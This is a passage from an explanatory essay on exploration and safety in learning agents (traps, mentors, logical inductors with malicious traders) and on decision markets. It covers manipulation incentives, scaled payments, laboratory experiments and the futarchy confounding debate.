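In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a more general result. They consider agents that receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, in any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every such environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still available from its current position. This standard is lenient, since an agent in an inescapable trap meets it by doing as well as possible there.

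The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action that comes ever closer to earning the maximum reward forever. Then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent never has a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with more than some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*, because an agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

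An asymptotically optimal agent can never stop trying a plan that it keeps having the chance to follow. To prove this, suppose an agent stops after 50 attempts. There is another computable environment, identical up to that point, in which the 51st attempt leads to the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it never makes the 51st attempt in either. It misses that reward in the second environment, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 attempts.

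A weaker version of the theorem covers agents that approach the optimum only on average, including one that uses Thompson sampling, so letting an agent's uncertainty determine how much it explores doesn't remove the danger. The theorem doesn't apply directly to decision auctions, which use a different criterion, but the exceptions are similar. An auction doesn't have to test higher promises when its estimate is already at the maximum, and an agent that could reach heaven would have a reason to stop looking for something better.

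### Caution

A cautious agent can give up the guarantee that it will learn everything. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between two actions. The first always pays 0.5. The second either pays nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, or pays nothing forever. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the second action never paying, and weights each round's reward 10 per cent less than the previous round's. At the start, with this discounting, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 per round, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at round 100 and gets nothing, a later attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

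The agent may then miss a reward of 1 in every later round, but its decision is reasonable given its beliefs. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* similarly recommends that an agent make a trial only when the expected value of the information justifies it, partly because an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. The hope is to prove that only a belief in traps can stop an agent that follows this rule from learning.

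Even with such a proof, a malicious trader could supply the belief that taking 10 would destroy all value, just by pricing 10 that way. No information would then be worth the risk, so the agent would never take 10, the contracts would be void in every round, and the bet would never be tested. Caution handles the button well only if the beliefs behind it come from something other than untested bets.

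### Asking for help

No method of learning from the agent's own actions alone can solve this problem in general. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show why with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One of two untried actions brings high rewards forever, the other brings low rewards forever, and nothing shows which is which. An agent that takes the first action with probability q chooses correctly with probability q if the first action is the good one, and 1 − q if the second is. These probabilities can't both exceed 1/2, however much computing time the agent has.

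A *mentor*, an adviser who already knows how to act safely, can provide the missing information. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting its mentor choose, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from it. They prove that the probability of handing over the choice tends to zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. The proof assumes that Mentee's initial beliefs give nonzero probability to the true environment and to how the mentor actually acts.

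In a test, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares with traps that deducted 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and let the mentor choose in about 7 per cent of steps. Only its exploration is safe, though, and it can still walk into a trap by acting on its own mistaken beliefs. The guarantee would then compare it with a mentor in the same trap.

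In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) set a stricter standard. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99.9 per cent safe in every round has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. They show that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its mentor at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided all risk.

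Their positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the usual setting, where mistakes are not fatal. What the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly as safe in similar situations, so that safety falls by at most L times the distance between them, for some fixed L. Under these assumptions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both tend to zero. The 2025 paper extends this to earning high rewards in environments with infinitely many states. It compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same place, so an early disaster counts against the agent.

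The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about similar situations. Suppose that copying the mentor's advice becomes fatal if the agent is 10 centimetres further along a cliff path. Then L is at least 10 per metre, and to guarantee an added risk of at most 1 per cent, the agent needs advice from within a millimetre of where it stands. The agent doesn't have to know L, but if L is large, the guarantee may take a very long time to become useful.

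A mentor would also help against a malicious trader. If the mentor sometimes takes 10 and never presses the button, contracts on 10 are settled and contracts on the button stay void, which is what the agent needs. But if the mentor never takes 10 either, contracts on 10 stay void too, and the trader still can't lose money on them. An earlier result by Kosoy (2019), which Plaut and colleagues discuss, avoids this problem by assuming that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The result covers environments with finitely many states.

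The work on mentors and on cautious agents does not address prices that a rich trader can distort. The decisive result would be an agent built on a logical inductor that defeats every malicious trader blocking a harmless action and keeps its total chance of ever taking a ruinous action below a preset limit. "Heaven or Hell" shows that such an agent needs outside information, but does not establish how much it needs.

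The mentor's choices can also mislead the agent in the way that random trials do. In Garrabrant's game with the prediction reward, suppose the agent usually takes 10 and a mentor rarely steps in to take 5, at moments the market doesn't foresee. The mentor then earns about 0.006 where the agent would have earned 0.011, so the agent concludes that the mentor's advice is bad. The mentor can demonstrate the value of 5 only if the market knows when the mentor is about to choose.

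## What decision markets with human traders show

People can also use betting prices to make decisions, and they have the same problem with bets that never settle. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed that an organisation run one betting market for each of its options, take the option with the best forecast, and return the stakes on all the others. This is called a *decision market*, and Hanson calls its use in government *futarchy*. Researchers have since studied decision markets with proofs, with paid volunteers and, in 2025, with a public bet on two coins.

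### Talking down the better option

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a manager will hire developer A or B and wants the one more likely to finish a project on time. The markets give A a 60 per cent chance and B an 80 per cent chance. An expert who bets last believes the right figures are 70 and 80. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B. The market on A is then void, and the expert earns nothing on B because that forecast was already right. But the expert can correct A's figure to 70 per cent and lower B's to 65. The manager then hires A, and the expert collects a reward for improving A's forecast and loses nothing for lying about B, because the market on B is void.

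Many of these markets pay by a *scoring rule*, a formula that scores a forecast once the result is known. Each participant receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one before it. A common rule, in dollars, is

score = 1 − 2 × (result − forecast)²

where the result is 1 if the developer finishes on time and 0 if not. Raising A's forecast from 60 to 70 per cent earns 14 cents if A is on time and loses 26 cents if A is late. For someone who believes in the 70 per cent, that is worth 2 cents on average.

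Unlike the malicious trader in the 5-and-10 game, this expert lies for profit. The expert would have no reason to lie if the initial forecast for A had been right.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues report that Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy in a decision market whose manager always takes the option with the highest forecast. If the manager instead consults a single adviser, the right payments can induce the adviser to reveal the best option, but not to give accurate forecasts for the options the manager then rejects.

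### When honest betting pays best

Chen and colleagues found that a decision market can reward honesty after all if it meets two conditions:

- Every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are.
- The market divides the payment for the chosen option by the chance that option had.

If the manager chooses an option with probability d and pays the expert score/d when it is chosen, the expert's average payment is d × score/d, which equals the score. This is the same average payment as if the manager could try every option and see all the results, so nobody gains by steering the choice. The theorem assumes that participants want the highest average payment for their current forecast and don't otherwise care which option is chosen. Someone who bets several times may still gain by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

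Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other one 5 per cent of the time. The expert's average gains are then as follows:

| How the manager chooses and pays | Honest expert (dollars) | Expert who talks B down to 65 per cent (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Always hires the favourite, ordinary payments | 0 | +0.020 |
| Hires the favourite 95 per cent of the time, ordinary payments | +0.001 | +0.017 |
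| Hires the favourite 95 per cent of the time, payments divided by the chance | +0.020 | −0.025 |

Random choice alone hardly helps, because the lie still makes the manager much more likely to hire A. With scaled payments, the lie about B costs 4.5 cents on average and gains nothing.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely picks, unless those questions count for proportionally more when picked. The paper also shows that every payment rule that works must scale the part of the payment that depends on the result in this way.

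Every payment rule needs the random choice to reward honest forecasts. Suppose A has no chance of being hired, and two experts agree about B, but one gives A a 70 per cent chance of finishing on time and the other gives A 10 per cent. Both experts expect the same payment from any given forecast, since A's result never affects it. The same forecast is therefore best for both, even though they would have to give different forecasts to be honest.

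Getting honest forecasts this way creates two difficulties for the manager. First, the manager must really be prepared to hire the developer who looks worse, and the experts must believe it, which Chen and colleagues consider a serious practical obstacle. Second, the payments can be very large, because they are divided by the chance that the developer is hired. If the forecast for A has moved from 60 to 70 per cent, the manager owes the experts at most 14 cents at ordinary rates. With a budget of 2 dollars, A must therefore have at least a 7 per cent chance of being hired (0.14/2). A chance of 1 per cent requires a budget of 14 dollars, and a chance of one in a million requires 140,000 dollars. If the chance can come arbitrarily close to zero, the manager's possible loss has no limit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) names this, together with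 the wide spread of rewards, as a main drawback of the method.

A manager with only one adviser can avoid choosing at random by asking only for a recommendation and offering a share of the profit. The adviser then has the same interest as the manager, much like the winner of a decision auction. But an adviser who mistakenly believes that 10 brings nothing will recommend 5 every time, and the profits from 5 will never correct that belief.

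### Scaled payments and a fixed budget

Density-zero exploration is slow because its trials become ever rarer, and scaled payments seem to fix this. Suppose the agent in the 5-and-10 game tries 10 with probability 1/n in round n, and a malicious trader sells contracts on 10 at 40 cents. Without scaling, the trader loses 60 cents per contract when the agent tries 10, so its expected loss per contract is 0.60/n dollars, which soon becomes negligible. If the market divides payments by 1/n, the trader loses 0.60 × n dollars per contract in a trial, so its expected loss is 60 cents per contract in every round.

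But a trader's budget has to cover the full payment due in a trial, not just the average loss. With 98 dollars, the malicious trader can sell this much:

| Round | Loss per scaled contract in a trial (dollars) | Expected loss per contract (dollars) | Contracts it can afford to sell | Expected loss on all of them (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.63 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.0163 | 0.0098 |
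| 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 0.60 | 0.000163 | 0.000098 |

The last column equals 98/n, which is also what the trader would expect to lose if it staked all its money at ordinary rates, so the scaling cancels out. When traders choose their own quantities, a scaled contract in round n is the same as n ordinary ones, and any trader with enough money to back it could already have ordered n ordinary contracts.

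The opposing traders have to shrink their orders too. In round 100, the buyer of a scaled contract at 40 cents risks 40 dollars, so traders with 2 dollars can buy a twentieth of a contract. If a trial follows, they win 3 dollars from the malicious trader, the same as without scaling. It still takes four trials to end that trader's control of the price, and scaling doesn't make the trials happen any sooner.

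Scaling does stop a trader that sells one contract a round regardless of the stakes. In round 164 its total risk would reach 98.40 dollars, so its copy with a budget of 98 dollars has to trim the order and then stops for good. But an honest trader that buys one contract a round at 40 cents reaches the same limit in round 246. On both sides, only traders that shrink their orders survive.

In a decision market with human traders, someone with more money can take on the risk of losses. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that transfers this risk from the organiser to a third party. A logical inductor has no such third party, so the traders' own budgets have to cover every possible loss.

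An insurer would also need its own estimate of the utility of 10, an action that nobody had tried, and the outcome would depend on whether that estimate happened to be right. If the insurer expected a utility of 1, it would charge the malicious trader 60 cents per contract in every round, and the fees would ruin the trader even if 10 was never tried. If it expected 10 to bring nothing, it would see no risk and charge nothing.

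### Manipulation in the laboratory

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) reports two online experiments that tested whether people actually exploit voided bets. Each of two urns held 100 balls, of which either 32 or 68 were black. A computer played a manager whose goal was to draw a black ball, and it chose an urn based on the prices in two betting markets. The participants, recruited through the job site Mechanical Turk, knew exactly what was in each urn. They traded for eight rounds and earned about 2.50 dollars on average, depending on their results. A test of the rules beforehand excluded nearly half of the applicants.

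In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone against an automated market maker, under one of four rules. Depending on the rule, the computer drew from both urns, picked one at random, always took the urn with the higher price, or favoured that urn without always taking it. The researchers compared rounds in which lying would be profitable with rounds in which it wouldn't.

People did lie when it paid, but only a little. In those rounds, the combined pricing error in the two markets was about 33 points when the computer drew from both urns, and almost 6 points higher when prices affected the choice. In the other rounds, the rule made no significant difference. Over all rounds, the worse urn ended up with the higher price this often:

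| Rule | Worse urn has the higher price | Computer draws from the worse urn |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from both urns | 17.4 per cent | does not apply |
| Picks an urn at random | 18.9 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| Favours the higher price | 21.5 per cent | 40.2 per cent |
| Always takes the higher price | 21.8 per cent | 21.8 per cent |

Teschner and colleagues conclude that a random element does more harm than the manipulation it is supposed to prevent. Their figures support this for the very random rule they used. The figures don't count against the theorem, because the researchers don't describe dividing payments by each urn's chance of being chosen, and without that step lying remains profitable. A less random rule might also do better. Suppose scaled payments reduced the share of misleading prices to 18.9 per cent, the level seen when prices had no influence. The computer could then take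 the less favoured urn 4 per cent of the time and still draw from the worse urn in only 21.4 per cent of rounds, slightly less often than under the rule that always follows the price.

The second experiment put 186 people in pairs to compare the random rule with the rule that always takes the higher price, and found no sign of manipulation. A second trader makes lying risky, because that person can push the price of the better urn back up, get it chosen, and profit from the correction. The paper's claim that manipulation is "eliminated" is stronger than its data allow. The estimated effect on the pricing error was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5, so an effect as large as the one in the first experiment is well within the margin of error.

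Even if a partner does stop manipulation, the partner needs enough money to move the price to where the choice changes, since otherwise the correcting bet is void as well. In the 5-and-10 game, the traders who know the value of 10 have 2 dollars against 98, which is too little to change the choice. Teschner and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Deck and colleagues in which manipulators misled the people watching the market. Those manipulators had an outside interest in misleading the watchers, which makes them more like a program that sells 10 whether or not it profits.

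The threat of manipulation can do damage even when nobody manipulates the market. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports another experiment, in which managers who merely suspected manipulation made too little use of the prices and chose worse policies as a result.

### Effects or correlations

In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight criticised decision markets on different grounds in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A conditional bet measures how likely a result is if one *observes* that the organisation took an option. Dynomight argued that it does not measure how likely the result is if the organisation *decides* to take that option. The two can differ because the choice itself may carry information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a post from 2015, had already argued that such markets could lead a society to the wrong decision, and Abram Demski, who later proposed predictable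 exploration, raised the objection in 2017.

In one of Dynomight's examples, people bet on two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B has a 59 per cent chance of being a coin that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which kind B is. The organiser then flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

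Before the announcement, a bet on B landing heads is worth almost a dollar. If B is the heads coin, its price rises to the maximum, the organiser flips it, and the bet pays. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses and the buyer gets the stake back. So B costs far more than A, although everyone knows that A is more likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey turned the example into a real market, and people bid as Dynomight had predicted. By the time the market closed, though, it was public which kind of coin B was, and the right coin had the higher price. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* covers this test of the dispute and several others.

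Dynomight then changed the example so that the error could last until the choice. Each day, there is a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser chooses at once by the current prices, and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns what B is. Each event is equally likely to come first. If q is the probability that B is the heads coin, and the organiser takes B whenever the choice comes first, a bet on B goes ahead with probability 1/2 + q/2 and wins with probability q. Its fair price is

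q / (1/2 + q/2) = 2q / (1 + q)

For q = 0.59, the price of coin B is about 74 cents, compared with 60 for coin A, so an organiser who chooses early picks the slightly worse coin. The loss can be much larger. For q = 0.45, the price of B is 62 cents, and the organiser still prefers it to coin A, which is 15 percentage points more likely to land heads.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices are badly biased in both examples and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when new information arrives after the market sets a price and then affects the choice. An organisation can avoid this by announcing a decision just before making it and letting people who know what the decision-makers know trade. If the time of the choice is uncertain, the organisation can hold a separate market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. Hanson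 and Dynomight agree that prices conditional on a random choice do not have this bias.

Hanson's argument about these two examples is the stronger one, because his changes would remove the error in both. It is harder to say whether real organisations can follow his advice, because information leaks out all the time and decisions rarely happen on schedule. There is still little field evidence. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* examines markets that decide on proposals by their expected effect on the value of a digital token. It describes several hypothetical attacks in which a proposer raises the price conditional on approval without adding any value, and concludes that such markets still need human reviewers.

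Hanson's timing rules would not help the agent in the 5-and-10 game. It already acts on the day's prices as soon as the market sets them, and the bets on 10 are still void. Random choice is the only remedy in this dispute that also settles bets on neglected options.

### People and listed programs

The parts of the proofs that concern only payments also apply to a logical inductor. If an option is never chosen, its result can't affect what anyone receives, whether the bettor is a person or a program, and the arithmetic of the two coins is the same for both. But the theorem on honest betting describes what a participant who wants money would report, and a program on the list of traders follows the same rule whether or not honesty earns it more money. Better incentives can affect such a market only by moving money from some programs to others, which requires bets that settle.

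The experimental results don't carry over to logical inductors in this way. The experiments measured how often people who understood the rules told a profitable lie, which depends on their honesty, attention and fear of being caught by a partner. Eight rounds with one or two people can't show how much money the malicious traders in a logical inductor would have when the agent decides. The participants knew exactly what both urns held, so an honest trader always knew which price to correct. People can also bring in outside money when they see a bargain, while a trader in a logical inductor has only its budget and winnings.

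Simulations come closer to logical induction than markets with human traders do. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulates a decision market with scaled payments in which the traders are learning programs, each holding part of the information needed for the decision. But these programs adjust their forecasts to earn higher scores, so they respond to incentives much as people do. A closer test would use programs with fixed rules and limited money, and record how often the wealthy ones keep a good option from being tried.
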